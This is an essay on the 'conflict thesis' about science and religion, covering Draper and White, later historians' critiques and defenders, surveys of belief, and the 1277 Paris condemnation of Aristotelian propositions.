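# The conflict thesis and its use in arguments about AI and knowledge

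## What is the conflict thesis, and who created it?

Historians use the term "conflict thesis" for the claim that science and religion are inherently and perpetually opposed, and that this opposition explains the history of science. In a familiar version, the medieval Church kept people ignorant until science broke free. In June 2026 the computer scientist Yann LeCun told a United Nations conference that limiting access to AI for security reasons was "akin to medieval obscurantism", according to the transcript that Belshaw (2026) published in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. His comparison draws on that version of the thesis.

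The conflict thesis holds that science and religion clash because of what they are, so conflict will recur wherever they meet, and that these clashes explain when science advanced and when it stalled. This is a stronger claim than that churchmen sometimes punished people for what they taught about nature, or that some believers fought Darwin, which nobody disputes. *Disentangling the Histories of Science and Religion*, an essay in the *ISCAST Journal*, lists the stories that usually accompany the thesis: Christianity put an end to Greek science, the Middle Ages were a time of intellectual darkness, and the Church imprisoned and tortured Galileo. Most historians of science now prefer the complexity thesis, the view that relations between science and religion varied by place, time and person and fit no single pattern.

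Two nineteenth-century authors, both working in New York State, did the most to spread the conflict thesis. Each was involved in a separate dispute of his own at the time.

### Draper and the papacy

John William Draper (1811–1882), who taught chemistry at New York University, published his *History of the Conflict Between Religion and Science* in 1874. He described the history of science as a narrative of "two contending powers", the expanding human intellect on one side and the pressure of traditional faith and human interests on the other. He argued that a religion based on divine revelation cannot admit that the revelation needs improving, so faith stays fixed while knowledge grows. He thought the two must eventually disagree visibly, and that a revelation must be intolerant of contradiction.

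Draper arranged the past as a series of struggles. The first was over the nature of God and ended in the rise of Islam, which he called the Southern Reformation. The second was over the soul, particularly the doctrine that individual souls flow out of a universal intelligence and return to it. Then came the struggle over the position of the Earth, with Galileo leading the side of science, and a lesser dispute over the Earth's age. Next came the Protestant Reformation. Another struggle, over whether God intervenes in the world or leaves it to fixed laws, was under way as he wrote. Of the struggles he considered finished, only those over the Earth's position and age look much like science against a church. The rise of Islam and the Reformation set one faith against another, and they belong in a history of science only if one already assumes that the Church of Rome is science's enemy.

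Draper's target was the Roman Church. He explained that this was generally what he meant by "Christianity", because the Roman Church had the most members, made the largest demands and had commonly used civil power to enforce them. In his view, the Greek Church had always welcomed knowledge, and the Protestant churches had mostly avoided compulsion. He also said he would pay little regard to moderate opinions, because extremists decide the outcome of such conflicts. Setting the moderates aside made it very likely that he would find two opposing camps.

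The historian John Hedley Brooke, in a passage that the Theopolis Institute quotes, took Draper's history to be partly a reaction to a recent papal letter, *Quanta cura*. Pope Pius IX had issued it to his bishops in 1864, together with the Syllabus, a list of modern opinions that he condemned. In 1869 he opened the Vatican Council, which declared the pope infallible the following year. Draper's last chapter, *The Impending Crisis*, supports Brooke's reading. It is largely a chronicle of church politics up to the ballot of 13 July 1870, in which 451 of 601 voters approved infallibility.

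In the same chapter, Draper used the history of science as evidence against the new dogma of papal infallibility. He reasoned that a pope who cannot err about religion cannot err about astronomy either, so the Church's errors about the shape, motion and age of the Earth disproved its claim to infallibility. This reasoning explains why Galileo's case was useful to him. But its first step is wrong, because the Council claimed infallibility only for a pope's formal definitions of faith and morals.

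In his best-known line, also from *The Impending Crisis*, Draper wrote that "Roman Christianity and Science" are "absolutely incompatible" and that mankind must choose between them. But in the next paragraph he wrote that science and Protestantism could easily make peace if Protestants kept to Luther's principle that each person may interpret Scripture for himself. He reasoned that anyone free to interpret the Bible should be equally free to interpret nature. An obvious objection was that John Calvin, a founder of Protestantism, was involved in the burning of the physician and theologian Michael Servetus in 1553. Draper replied that Calvin had acted on Catholic principles he had not yet abandoned, reasoning that would excuse Protestantism from blame for any persecution by Protestants.

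### White and Cornell

Andrew Dickson White (1832–1918) was a historian and the first president of Cornell University. He and the founder, Ezra Cornell, wanted a university that no church controlled, and White refused to impose religious tests on students or professors. Clergymen across the state denounced the university. One Protestant bishop wanted every professor to be ordained. A minister told his synod that the naturalist Louis Agassiz was preaching Darwinism and atheism at Cornell, although Agassiz believed firmly in God and was a leading opponent of Darwin. White tried conciliation first, and when that failed, he answered with a public lecture.

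Lindberg and Numbers (1987), in *Beyond War and Peace*, date White's lecture to December 1869, at Cooper Union in New York City, and note that the *New-York Daily Tribune* printed it the next day as "The Battle-Fields of Science". Some later accounts give 1874 for the lecture, or for the short book that grew out of it. The newspaper printing settles the lecture's date as 1869, and the prefatory note to the book, *The Warfare of Science*, is dated March 1876. White then published "New Chapters" in *The Popular Science Monthly* from 1885 to 1895, and in 1896 he combined all this work in the two-volume *A History of the Warfare of Science with Theology in Christendom*. He therefore lectured on the subject before Draper's book appeared, but published his own first book on it afterward.

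White claimed that interfering with science in the supposed interest of religion has always gravely harmed both, however conscientious the people interfering, and that free investigation has always benefited both in the end, however dangerous to religion it seemed at the time. He called this "a rule to which history shows not one exception", so one well-documented exception would refute him. This makes his version far easier to test than Draper's account of contending powers.

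White's confidence came from a theological argument as well as from the historical record. He argued first that truths from God must agree, whether people find them in the human heart or in a fossil. He reasoned that each kind of inquiry could therefore follow its own methods without supervision from the other, and that the two must eventually meet because "Truth is one". He then used history to show what happened when people would not wait for them to meet.

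He went through the sciences one at a time as battlefields, and after his first battle, over the shape of the Earth, he reckoned up what each side had gained. The churchmen who defended a flat Earth, on his telling, had only driven good men out of religion, by planting in them the "most unfortunate conviction" that science and religion are enemies. It is a strange phrase to find in a book that did so much to plant it. (The flat-Earth story is also largely wrong. As Lindberg and Numbers point out, hardly any medieval Christian scholar doubted that the Earth was a sphere.)

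Lindberg and Numbers trace how White changed his name for science's enemy from "religion" in 1869 to "ecclesiasticism" in 1876 and "dogmatic theology" in 1896. By 1896 he separated theology, which treated the Bible as a scientific text, from religion, which meant recognising a higher power and living by the Golden Rule. His central claim changed much less. He repeated it in 1896 in almost the same words, and he had already granted in 1876 that Christianity "has fostered science often".

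In his 1896 preface, White distinguished his view from Draper's. He thought Draper had seen a struggle between science and religion, when the real one was between science and dogmatic theology. White also criticized Protestants, whom Draper had spared and who had been attacking White for years. In *The Warfare of Science*, he wrote that Copernicus avoided Wittenberg, the Lutheran centre, for the same reason he avoided Rome. Draper ended by writing of fraud and imposture, but White thought that some of the worst interference had come from "the best of men". Draper, at least when he wrote in general terms, held that the clash followed from the nature of faith, whereas White believed that people could have avoided it and soon would.

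White's version had a more lasting influence. Lindberg and Numbers judge that no work did more to make the public see science and religion as adversaries. They attribute part of its success to White's footnotes, which made it look like sound scholarship.

### An older Protestant argument

The historian James Ungureanu argued in an article (2018), and then at book length in *Science, Religion, and the Protestant Tradition*, that both men took over a story liberal Protestants had been telling for generations. *Science, Religion, and Nineteenth-Century Protestantism* (2022) makes the case more plainly and includes several forerunners from the 1830s. The astronomer John Herschel wrote that scientific progress was in eclipse for nearly eighteen centuries, until Galileo and Bacon. About forty years before Draper's book, the geologist Charles Lyell described the history of his subject as "a constant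 and violent struggle between new opinions and ancient doctrines". William Whewell, whose histories of science were standard for decades, complained of medieval dogmatism and a medieval belief in a flat Earth.

Ungureanu traces the argument through English Protestantism. Sixteenth-century reformers had accused Rome of burying the faith of the apostles under ceremonies and invented doctrines. In the seventeenth century the Cambridge Platonists, a loose group of clergymen and scholars, recommended a reasonable Christianity against both Catholic "superstition" and Puritan zeal. The Latitudinarians, Anglican clergy who played down disputes over doctrine, used the new study of nature to defend this reasonable Christianity. Around 1700 the deists extended the old charges against Rome to every established church, including their own. They argued that priests had corrupted a natural religion that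 anyone could reach by reason. Nineteenth-century writers on science could reuse this story almost unchanged, with theology as the corrupting influence and scientific discovery as the cure.

In this reading, Draper and White meant to rescue religion from the clergy. In his 1863 history of European thought, Draper had called Christianity a gift of God and church organisations a human invention, and dated Christianity's corruption to the emperor Constantine. White wrote that the most mistaken of all mistaken ideas was the belief that science and religion are enemies.

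The evidence for Ungureanu's account is good for White and mixed for Draper. White's religious purpose is plain as early as 1876, and a Lutheran bishop wrote a friendly introduction to the Swedish translation of White's short book. Even so, some readers could not see what White was leaving them to believe. One correspondent, Mary Eaton, asked what he would give people in place of the revelation he was teaching them to doubt. Draper's favorable treatment of Protestants and his picture of a pure early faith fit the account. But he also wrote that faith is "in its nature unchangeable, stationary", with no exception for Protestants, and remarked in his last chapter that religions do not endure forever. Those sentences come very close to the full conflict thesis, and readers who took them at face value were not misreading him.

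Joseph McCabe, a former Catholic monk who became a campaigning atheist, repeated much of Draper and White's history in a popular pamphlet of 1927. He dropped their hope of saving religion and, according to Ungureanu, cheered its decline. The thesis also entered the universities. Lindberg and Numbers report that George Sarton, who did more than anyone to make the history of science an academic profession in the United States, found White's argument so convincing that he wanted to extend it to non-Christian cultures.

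### "Science" and "religion" before the nineteenth century

Draper and White wrote as if science and religion had opposed each other since antiquity. People in most of the centuries they covered would not have recognised the two sides. Whewell coined the word "scientist" only in the 1830s. In medieval Latin, *scientia* meant any organised body of knowledge, and many theologians counted their own subject as one. *Religio* meant piety or worship, and "the religious" were monks, friars and nuns.

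The nearest thing to science in a medieval university was natural philosophy, the study of nature before the modern sciences, which masters taught mainly from Aristotle. It covered motion, the elements, the weather, animals and the soul, as well as questions on which theologians had strong views, such as whether the world had a beginning. Astronomy was a branch of mathematics. Astronomers calculated where the planets would appear, while natural philosophers explained what the heavens were made of and why they moved.

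People are no easier to divide between science and religion than subjects are. Lindberg and Numbers mention Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century bishop, and Nicholas of Cusa, a fifteenth-century cardinal, who both freely discussed whether the Earth might move. A historian can't assign such men to science or religion alone, because they belonged to both. It makes more sense to ask which authority stopped whom from teaching what.

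### Faculties, bishops, inquisitors and censors

Students at the University of Paris began in the arts faculty, usually in their teens, and learned logic and natural philosophy. Some went on to medicine, law or theology. Theology ranked highest and took longest, often more than ten years after arts. Arts masters therefore taught Aristotle's physics to most students. The theologians, many of whom had attended the same lectures, claimed final authority wherever Aristotle's work touched on God, creation or the soul.

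The university had grown out of schools around the cathedral, and the bishop of Paris kept some power over it. The cathedral's chancellor granted the right to teach. The bishop could issue a numbered list of forbidden teachings, each called an article, and excommunicate anyone who taught them, which cut them off from the sacraments. His orders applied only in his diocese, so a master at Oxford or Toulouse could ignore them. A master in Paris could appeal to the pope.

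There were several inquisitions, though Draper wrote of "the Inquisition" as if one body had been at work since the Middle Ages. From the thirteenth century, popes appointed individual inquisitors for particular regions. The Spanish Inquisition, founded in 1478, answered largely to the Spanish crown. The Roman Inquisition, which dealt with Galileo, was a separate tribunal of cardinals that Pope Paul III founded in 1542, when Protestantism was spreading, to judge cases of heresy. It could question suspects, imprison them, make them renounce an opinion and ban their books.

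The Church responded to the further problem of printing with the Index and with licensing. The Index was the Catholic list of books that no one could read, either at all or until a censor had corrected them. Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman version in 1559, and a revised list followed in 1564. The Index dealt mostly with books already in circulation, while licensing required an author or printer to get approval before publishing. A church council had made licensing a general rule for printed books in 1515, and the local bishop or his delegate usually decided whether to approve a book.

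Protestant governments licensed books as well. When the English Parliament ordered in 1643 that books be licensed, the poet John Milton attacked the order in *Areopagitica* (1644). He told the members that he had visited the elderly Galileo, a prisoner of the Inquisition, and that Italian scholars had complained to him that such controls had harmed learning in their country. Parliament was then at war with a king whom many of its members suspected of favouring Rome, so Milton could hardly have chosen a more damaging comparison than the Inquisition.

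## Why do historians reject the conflict thesis, and who still defends a version of it?

No historian of science denies that the censors Milton complained about existed. But the conflict thesis combines three claims, and people who argue about it often defend one while their opponents attack another.

The strongest version of the conflict thesis is that science and religion must conflict because of what they are. A weaker version is that they usually conflicted in the past, and the weakest is that particular serious conflicts occurred. The historian of science Colin Russell similarly distinguished famous clashes, such as the one over Darwin, from the belief that these clashes arise from a constant hostility. He added that people who believe this usually assume science will win in the end.

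The modest claim, that science and religion have sometimes conflicted, is true, and Galileo's trial is enough to establish it. The claim that conflict is their usual relation is false, according to everything historians have found since the 1970s. The claim that conflict is inevitable is harder to judge because it can mean two things. If it means that open conflict breaks out wherever science and religion meet, the many long periods of peace between them count against it. But it may mean only that scientific and religious ways of deciding what to believe are incompatible. Historical evidence can't settle that, since incompatible methods can coexist for centuries without open conflict.

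### The historians' case

In the *Introduction* to a collection on the subject, Lightman (2019) names James Moore's *The Post-Darwinian Controversies* (1979) as one of the first historical works to question the thesis. Moore asked who had started describing the past as a war between science and religion, and why. He complained that for a century writers had been unable to discuss Darwin without writing of battles, truces and surrenders.

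Much of the work since then has tested famous episodes one at a time. Lindberg and Numbers edited *God and Nature* (1986), and Numbers later edited *Galileo Goes to Jail* (2009), which rebuts twenty-five myths. These include the beliefs that Newton's physics left no need for God and that Darwin destroyed natural theology, the attempt to learn about God from nature. This work discredited most of Draper's and White's evidence. But it could not by itself show what the relationship between science and religion was usually like, because someone could give up all twenty-five stories and still expect to find other examples of conflict.

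John Hedley Brooke gave a general account, the complexity thesis, in *Science and Religion: Some Historical Perspectives* (1991). He argued that religious belief could supply an assumption, a motive or a public justification for studying nature, and could influence the choice of method or the choice between rival theories. The historian Peter Harrison gives examples in his essay *Are Science and Religion in Conflict?* (Big Questions Online). Seventeenth-century writers thought of laws of nature as God's regular action on the world, Johannes Kepler saw his astronomy as a form of praise, and Francis Bacon defended useful science as Christian charity. Science and religion could therefore conflict at one of these points while agreeing at another, even in the same person.

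Brooke never denied that conflicts happened. Numbers recalls in *Simplifying complexity* (2010) that he named Brooke's view the "complexity thesis", but Lightman reports that Brooke considers it advice rather than a thesis: study each case before deciding what pattern it fits, if any. This makes it an odd rival to the conflict thesis, because a single exception would refute White's rule, but it's hard to imagine a discovery that would refute the claim that the history is complex.

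Some historians have therefore looked for patterns in particular places. Lightman summarises Miguel de Asúa's study of Catholicism in Argentina, which finds three periods. Between 1750 and 1810, science served the Jesuit missions and relations were harmonious. In the nineteenth century, a secularising party used evolution to attack the Church, and there was real conflict. After the First World War, conflicts became less common and the Church started its own scientific projects. If conflict followed from the nature of science and Catholicism, it should not have varied so much between periods.

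The historian John Heilbron, whom History for Atheists' *The Great Myths 16* quotes, concluded that for over six centuries the Catholic Church gave astronomy more money and social support than any other institution did. This strongly undermines the idea that the Church was usually an enemy of science. It is weaker evidence that astronomers were free to reach their own conclusions, because the Church needed them to calculate the date of Easter, and a patron can pay for a subject while policing its conclusions.

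Harrison makes a more radical objection in *The Territories of Science and Religion* (2015). The Theopolis Institute retells his opening comparison, in which a historian claims to have discovered a war between Israel and Egypt in 1600. The war is impossible because neither state existed then. Harrison thinks the same is true of an early modern war between science and religion. First Things' *Not Religion v. Science* explains that for Thomas Aquinas, in the thirteenth century, *scientia* was a habit of mind that a person strengthened by practising demonstrations, much as one gets better at geometry. Religion was likewise an inner virtue. In Harrison's account, the two gradually became external, one as a body of knowledge and the other as a system of belief, and only in the nineteenth century could they be rivals.

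Harrison's argument is a good reason to use the words "science" and "religion" carefully. Taken strictly, though, it means that the two could not have had good relations in 1600 either, since neither existed, yet Harrison himself writes that the evidence suggests mostly "positive relations". People in Cairo and Jerusalem could have fought each other in 1600, before today's states existed. Similarly, we can still ask whether churchmen stopped astronomers from teaching, whatever each side called its work.

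### How the Middle Ages acquired a flat Earth

Draper wrote that the papacy's traditions bound it to the flat Earth of Scripture until Magellan's expedition sailed around the world. Almost none of this is true, and historians can trace how the story grew.

A large part of the flat-earth myth comes from Washington Irving, the author of "Rip Van Winkle", who published a biography of Christopher Columbus in 1828. The historian Darin Hayton (2014), in *Washington Irving's Columbus and the Flat Earth*, describes how Irving went to Madrid to translate some newly published documents and decided to write a history instead. Where the documents were thin or dull, Irving made things up. In his main scene, a council at Salamanca, learned churchmen full of "monastic bigotry" quote the Bible against Columbus.

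Even in Irving's version, the churchmen's main objections assume a round Earth. They argue that the ocean is too wide to cross in less than three years and that nobody could survive the heat at the equator. They also cite St Augustine, who denied that people lived on the far side of the globe, because such people could not have crossed the ocean and so could not be descended from Adam. This is a poor theological objection to a factual claim, but it has nothing to do with a flat Earth. Irving also knew that Columbus was wrong about the distance. He wrote that the voyage had depended on "two happy errors", the beliefs that Asia stretched farther east than it does and that the Earth was smaller than it is.

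Later writers left these details out. Hayton shows that in 1837 Whewell admitted that most people had always known the Earth was round, though he singled out two Christian writers who had not. Draper kept Irving's list of biblical books and Church Fathers but dropped the council's sensible objections and Columbus's mistakes. By 1896 White could write that "the warfare of Columbus the world knows well". Peaceful Science's *The Myth of the Myth* identifies the French scholar Antoine-Jean Letronne as a second source. Letronne portrayed the Church Fathers as fools whose arguments were "persecution, prison, and the stake", and few readers checked his footnotes because his reputation was so high.

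A few people did believe in a flat Earth. *Cosmas, the Tabernacle and the Flat Earth* (Hayton, 2013) discusses one of them, Cosmas Indicopleustes, a sixth-century Byzantine traveller who became a monk. But Cosmas wrote in Greek, and nobody translated his work into Latin until 1706, so he can hardly have misled the universities of western Europe.

Students there learned astronomy from a short textbook that Johannes de Sacrobosco wrote in about 1230 and that universities used for centuries. *The Sphere of Sacrobosco*, in Lynn Thorndike's translation (1949), gives several proofs that the Earth is round. An eclipse of the Moon that western observers see in the first hour of the night appears to people further east at about the third hour, so the Sun must have set earlier in the east. A traveller going south loses sight of some northern stars and sees new southern ones. A sailor at the top of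 a mast can still see a signal on the shore after a sailor at the foot of the mast has lost sight of it, although the lower sailor is nearer to the signal.

Sacrobosco then explained how to measure the Earth. An observer finds the height of the celestial pole with an astrolabe, an instrument for measuring angles in the sky, and travels due north until the pole stands one degree higher. That distance is 700 stades (an ancient unit of length), so the full 360 degrees give a circumference of 252,000 stades. To find the diameter, Sacrobosco subtracted one twenty-second of the circumference and divided the rest by three, which is equivalent to using 22/7 for pi and gives nearly 80,182 stades. An ordinary arts student in his teens could have come across this calculation more than two and a half centuries before Columbus sailed.

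The flat-earth legend survives partly because it makes a good insult. Hayton quotes President Obama telling a cheering audience that opponents of clean energy would have been founding members of the flat earth society in Columbus's day.

### Gingras and the two institutions

Yves Gingras, a historian and sociologist of science in Montreal, is the most prominent scholar who still thinks conflict deserves a central place. In *Readers' thoughts on science and religion*, a letter to *Physics Today*, Gingras (2018) describes the conflicts as a clash over the "social authority" of two institutions: organised religion, which wants to govern how people behave in the name of a creator, and organised science, which looks for natural explanations.

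Gingras's version is more careful than Draper's. In *From Conflict to Dialogue and All the Way Back. And Then Back Again* (Harrison and Gingras, 2018), an exchange about his book *Science and Religion: An Impossible Dialogue*, he says the conflicts were recurrent rather than constant. They involved astronomy, geology, biology, anthropology and the history of religions, but not mathematics or chemistry. This pattern makes sense because sacred books contain claims about the heavens, the Earth's past and human origins, but little about chemistry. Gingras argues that each of these sciences had to exclude miracles from its explanations to become independent. He points to books that the Catholic Church put on the Index between the 1700s and the 1940s, and to religious supporters of Darwin whom it excluded. He also quotes John Henry Newman, later a cardinal, who observed in 1855, nineteen years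 before Draper's book, that many people suspected a "certain contrariety" between religion and physical science.

Harrison (2017) reviewed Gingras's book severely in *From Conflict to Dialogue and All the Way Back*. He argued that Gingras's focus on institutions undermines his own argument, because the Church founded medieval universities and paid for Jesuit astronomy. He added that censorship was everywhere and most often targeted religious opinion. In Galileo's case, he argued, astronomers disagreed among themselves and so did Catholics, which makes it hard to treat the dispute as one between science and religion.

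Gingras has the stronger argument on that last point. A dispute between two groups can also divide each group internally, as when a strike divides both workers and managers. Harrison is right that censors did not single out science. Most of the other books on the Index were by heretics, but that did not make the ban any less harmful to an astronomer whose book was on it.

Harrison rightly objects that Gingras goes from showing that conflicts recurred to claiming that they were inevitable. Gingras's book calls clashes "often predictable and even inevitable", which his examples cannot show. Harrison agrees with Gingras that there were many cases of conflict in the last three hundred years, but adds that a history should also include cases of support and of indifference. By this point they agree about most of the facts and disagree about which ones a history should emphasize.

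They also argued about money. The Templeton Foundation, a charity, funds work that promotes dialogue between science and religion, and Gingras claims that it helped to push this theme into the history of science. The biologist Jerry Coyne sided with Gingras. *A (relatively) new book on the irreconcilability of science and religion* (2019), a post on Coyne's blog Why Evolution Is True, accuses Harrison of a gross conflict of interest for reviewing Gingras's book after receiving Templeton funds. Harrison had disclosed the funding in his review and said that none of it supported his historical books. His best answer is that the foundation dates from 1987, after Moore's book (1979) and *God and Nature* (1986) had appeared. Templeton money therefore cannot have created the historians' consensus, though the dates don't rule out an influence on later work.

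### Dawes on authority and Coyne on method

Gregory Dawes, a philosopher in New Zealand, defended a different version in *Galileo and the Conflict between Religion and Science* (2016). He argues that scientific communities and religions based on scripture have different attitudes to knowledge. These religions claim a source of knowledge apart from human reason, and they defer to tradition, hold their beliefs as certain, and resist radical criticism in ways the sciences do not. In his view, a believer who thinks God has spoken on a question has good reason to rank God's word above any human finding, and can reasonably try to shut down science that appears to contradict it. Dawes's argument does not depend on the persecutors being stupid or corrupt, as Draper's often did.

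An old reply is that scripture needs interpreting. In the early fifth century, Augustine warned Christians not to make fools of themselves by quoting the Bible against what educated pagans knew about the heavens from reason and experience. Theologians who followed his advice could rank revelation first and still accept astronomy that contradicted their reading of scripture. Harrison, in the discussion under his Big Questions Online essay, adds that scientists do not drop a theory at the first contrary fact either. The Copernicans kept their theory even though nobody could then detect stellar parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's apparent position that a moving Earth must produce.

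These replies limit what Dawes can claim but do not refute him. A stubborn astronomer usually has no power to arrest anyone, and theologians can interpret a passage flexibly only until some authority rules that it has one permitted meaning. Dawes has identified a lasting risk of conflict, which may not produce an actual conflict for centuries. Peaceful periods are therefore not evidence against his version of the conflict thesis, and it is probably the version that historians' evidence weakens least.

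Coyne argues that science and religion conflict in their methods, though he rejects what he calls the simplistic idea of continuous war. History for Atheists quotes his claim that both offer "ways of knowing about the universe", but that only those of science work. In his view, faith, scripture and revelation are not reliable guides to truth. In *Faith Versus Fact* he supports this by pointing out that religions contradict one another and have no agreed way to find out which is right, whereas scientists from any country can check each other's results.

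Many believers would answer that religion and science have different purposes. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed that science should deal with facts and religion with values. That works for some religion, but it does not describe creationists or anyone else who thinks scripture reports real events. Coyne can fairly say that these people make factual claims on bad grounds. But he is wrong to use this philosophical argument against historians, as History for Atheists points out. Even if faith is a hopeless way to find things out, it does not follow that religious people in the past obstructed those with better methods, and many of them used those methods alongside their faith.

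### The opposite error

Some writers who reject the idea of a perpetual war also deny that science and religion had any grounds for conflict. James Joseph Walsh, a Catholic historian of medicine, wrote *The Popes and Science* (1908) against White and dedicated it to the pope. He called the Church's supposed opposition to science "quite imaginary" for the most part, and blamed much of the belief in it on exaggeration of the Galileo case. Later, the Catholic physicist Stanley Jaki and the sociologist Rodney Stark claimed that science arose chiefly because of Christianity. Brooke criticised both, and *Galileo Goes to Jail* lists the idea that Christianity gave birth to modern science as one of its twenty-five myths.

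An article from The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical organisation, is a milder case that is easier to miss. It quotes the historian Timothy Larsen's view that the war between theology and science "was manufactured", meaning that nineteenth-century professionals promoted the image of a war to discredit the clergymen who were doing scientific work unpaid. That is a reasonable claim about the image. But the article then debunks two legends, about the flat Earth and about anaesthetics in childbirth, without describing any genuine clash, so a trusting reader would conclude there had been none. Even History for Atheists, which is usually careful, says that Newton, Kepler and Galileo "saw no 'conflict' at all". Galileo saw none between astronomy and his faith, but he knew that his astronomy had brought him into conflict with the Inquisition.

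Like claims that science and religion conflict, claims that they agree can serve political ends. Lightman describes Mehmet Alper Yalçınkaya's study of the conservative Turkish press between 1950 and 1970, where writers insisted that Islam and science agreed completely. They treated anyone who saw a conflict as a materialist, possibly a communist, who had lost touch with the nation.

### What scientists and the public believe

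The sociologist Elaine Howard Ecklund and her colleagues surveyed 9,422 biologists and physicists in France, Hong Kong, India, Italy, Taiwan, Turkey, Britain and the United States, and published the results in 2016. A minority in each place thought science and religion were in conflict, including 32% in Britain and 29% in the United States. The survey covered only two disciplines, though biology is where a sense of conflict might seem most likely.

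An earlier study of scientists at 21 American universities, by Ecklund and Jerry Park (2009), also found that most saw no conflict between science and religion. Scientists were more likely to see one if they did not attend religious services, and less likely if their colleagues viewed religion favourably. Upbringing and colleagues seem to shape this opinion, along with anything scientists learn from their research.

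Results for the general public depend heavily on the question asked. When the Pew Research Center polled 2,002 American adults in 2014, 59% said that science and religion were often in conflict, but only 30% said that science conflicted with their own beliefs. People who seldom or never went to church were the most likely to see a conflict between science and religion (73%, compared with 50% of weekly churchgoers). Harrison, drawing on a review by the sociologist Jonathan Hill, separates people who think conflict arises only when one side strays outside its subject, people who object to something specific such as evolution, and people who see an inherent conflict. The last group is 17% of the sample, and only about half of it sides with science, so roughly one American in twelve holds a view like the one now associated with Draper.

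## What did the bishop of Paris forbid in 1277, and did it help or harm science?

On 7 March 1277 the bishop of Paris, Étienne Tempier, forbade the city's university to teach 219 propositions, many of them drawn from Aristotle. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and pioneering historian of medieval science, argued that this ban started modern science. If he was right, the ban is a counterexample to White's claim that interfering with science for the sake of religion had always harmed both.

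### From banning Aristotle to requiring him

By the end of the twelfth century, translators had put most of Aristotle's books on nature into Latin. *The Condemnations of Paris of 1277 and the Origins of Modern Science* (Carroll, 2022) explains why these books worried conservative theologians. Aristotle held that the world had always existed, seemed to deny that the soul is immortal, and thought that science discovers necessary connections between causes and effects. If those connections were necessary, God did not seem free to make the world differently.

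In 1210 a council of bishops in Paris forbade lectures on Aristotle's natural philosophy, public or private, on pain of excommunication. Uckelman (2008) points out in *Logic and the condemnations of 1277* that the ban covered only Paris and only the arts faculty, so theologians could still use the books. A papal legate renewed the ban in 1215 and added Aristotle's *Metaphysics*. The University of Toulouse, which opened in 1229, advertised that students there could hear lectures on the books that Paris had banned.

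Pope Gregory IX kept the ban in 1231, but only until experts had removed the errors from the books. He had heard that they contained "both useful and useless matter" and did not want to lose the useful part. He appointed three masters to do the work, but one of them died the same year and nothing came of it. The ban faded. In 1255, forty-five years after the books were forbidden, the arts faculty made all of Aristotle's known works compulsory and issued a timetable giving the feast day by which lecturers had to finish each one.

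The theologians were still worried, and in December 1270 Tempier condemned thirteen propositions, which UC Davis' *Errors Condemned at Paris, 1241* gives in English. They included the claims that the world is eternal, that there was never a first man, that God does not know particular things, and that all human beings share a single intellect. The last idea came from Averroes, a twelfth-century Muslim philosopher whose commentaries on Aristotle were widely used. It seemed to leave no individual mind to face reward or punishment after death. None of the thirteen propositions concerned falling bodies or empty space.

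In 1272 the arts masters bound themselves by a statute not to debate purely theological questions such as the Trinity. They cited Aristotle's remark that a man who is not a geometer should not argue with a geometer. If a question touched both philosophy and faith, a master had to refute any argument against the faith or declare it entirely false. A master who decided such a question against the faith had three days after a warning to retract his decision, or the faculty would expel him as a heretic. The masters said they had agreed to this spontaneously, which Uckelman reasonably doubts.

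### Did the pope order the ban?

On 18 January 1277 Pope John XXI wrote to Tempier that he had heard of errors springing up in Paris. He told the bishop to find out who was spreading them and where, and to report back quickly, but did not ask him to condemn anything. Tempier published his list less than seven weeks later, apparently without reporting first. Historians long thought that an overzealous bishop had rushed to do more than the pope had asked, and his haste seemed to explain why the list is repetitive and hard to follow.

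The dates make it hard to believe that Tempier was acting on the pope's order. A letter took about a month to arrive from the papal court at Viterbo, so he would have had little more than two weeks to consult sixteen theologians and compile 219 articles. His preface mentioned complaints from important people but no order from the pope, which would have been his best authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Condemnation of 1277* says that the pope wrote again on 28 April, asking for the names and writings of the people responsible, and gave no sign of knowing that Tempier had already acted.

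The historian Hans Thijssen therefore thinks that Tempier was already preparing the list when the first letter arrived. He suggests that it grew out of a case against Siger of Brabant, a former arts master whom the inquisitor of France had summoned on suspicion of heresy in November 1276. No document shows that Tempier used the inquisitor's file, so this is a guess. But the preface's silence and the April letter are good evidence that he was not carrying out the pope's orders. Another historian, Sylvain Piron, has also found a plan in most of the list, which moves from God and the angels to the world, the soul and ethics. If he is right, the list was compiled less hastily than it might seem.

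In 1277 the bishop of Paris banned these teachings in his own diocese, on the advice of one faculty that had a long-standing quarrel with another. It is therefore misleading to say that "the Church" banned them.

### How the ban worked

Tempier excommunicated anyone who taught or defended one of the articles, or listened to someone teaching it. Offenders could avoid excommunication by reporting themselves within seven days to him or to the university's chancellor, though Tempier would still punish them in proportion to the offence. The rule about listening put students at risk as well as masters, and a student who reported himself would usually have exposed his teacher too. Tempier also condemned a book on courtly love, a manual of fortune-telling and unnamed works on magic.

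Authorities issued about sixteen lists of forbidden teachings at the University of Paris in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries. Most lists named the scholar at fault. In 1277 Bishop Tempier named no one and blamed "some scholars of arts", so any arts master who had discussed Aristotle on the soul or the heavens might wonder whether the bishop meant him.

A much milder ban followed at Oxford eleven days later. Robert Kilwardby, the archbishop of Canterbury, prohibited thirty propositions in grammar, logic and natural philosophy, with the agreement of the Oxford masters. He later explained that he had meant only to stop people from teaching them, not to call them heretical. A master who disobeyed would lose his post but could still receive the sacraments.

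In 1977 the historian Roland Hissette tried to discover whose opinions Tempier had condemned. He compared the articles with the known works of Siger and another arts master, Boethius of Dacia, and with three anonymous texts from the arts faculty. He identified sources for 79 of the 219 articles, with varying degrees of probability. Another 72 were uncertain, and he could not trace the remaining 68. Even where he found a match, the master was often quoting or paraphrasing Aristotle or an Arabic philosopher without giving his own view.

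Malcolm De Mowbray has suggested that some of the missing sources may be lost texts or things that students said in classroom debates. Others came from outside the arts faculty. Anthony Minnema traced an article that mentions a camel to a Latin translation of al-Ghazali, a Persian theologian. Some articles resemble the teaching of Thomas Aquinas, who had died exactly three years before the list appeared, though scholars disagree about whether Tempier was targeting him. Hissette's results make it unsafe to treat the list as a record of what people in Paris believed. They don't show that Tempier invented his opponents, because in the preface he accuses the arts scholars of spreading these errors, not of originating them.

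### The doctrine of two truths

In the preface, Tempier accused the arts scholars of treating some claims as true in philosophy but false for a Catholic, "as though there were two contrary truths". People later called this the doctrine of double truth and attributed it to Siger and Boethius. Scholars now agree that no medieval author held it. Siger and Boethius thought that when reason and faith disagreed, faith was right.

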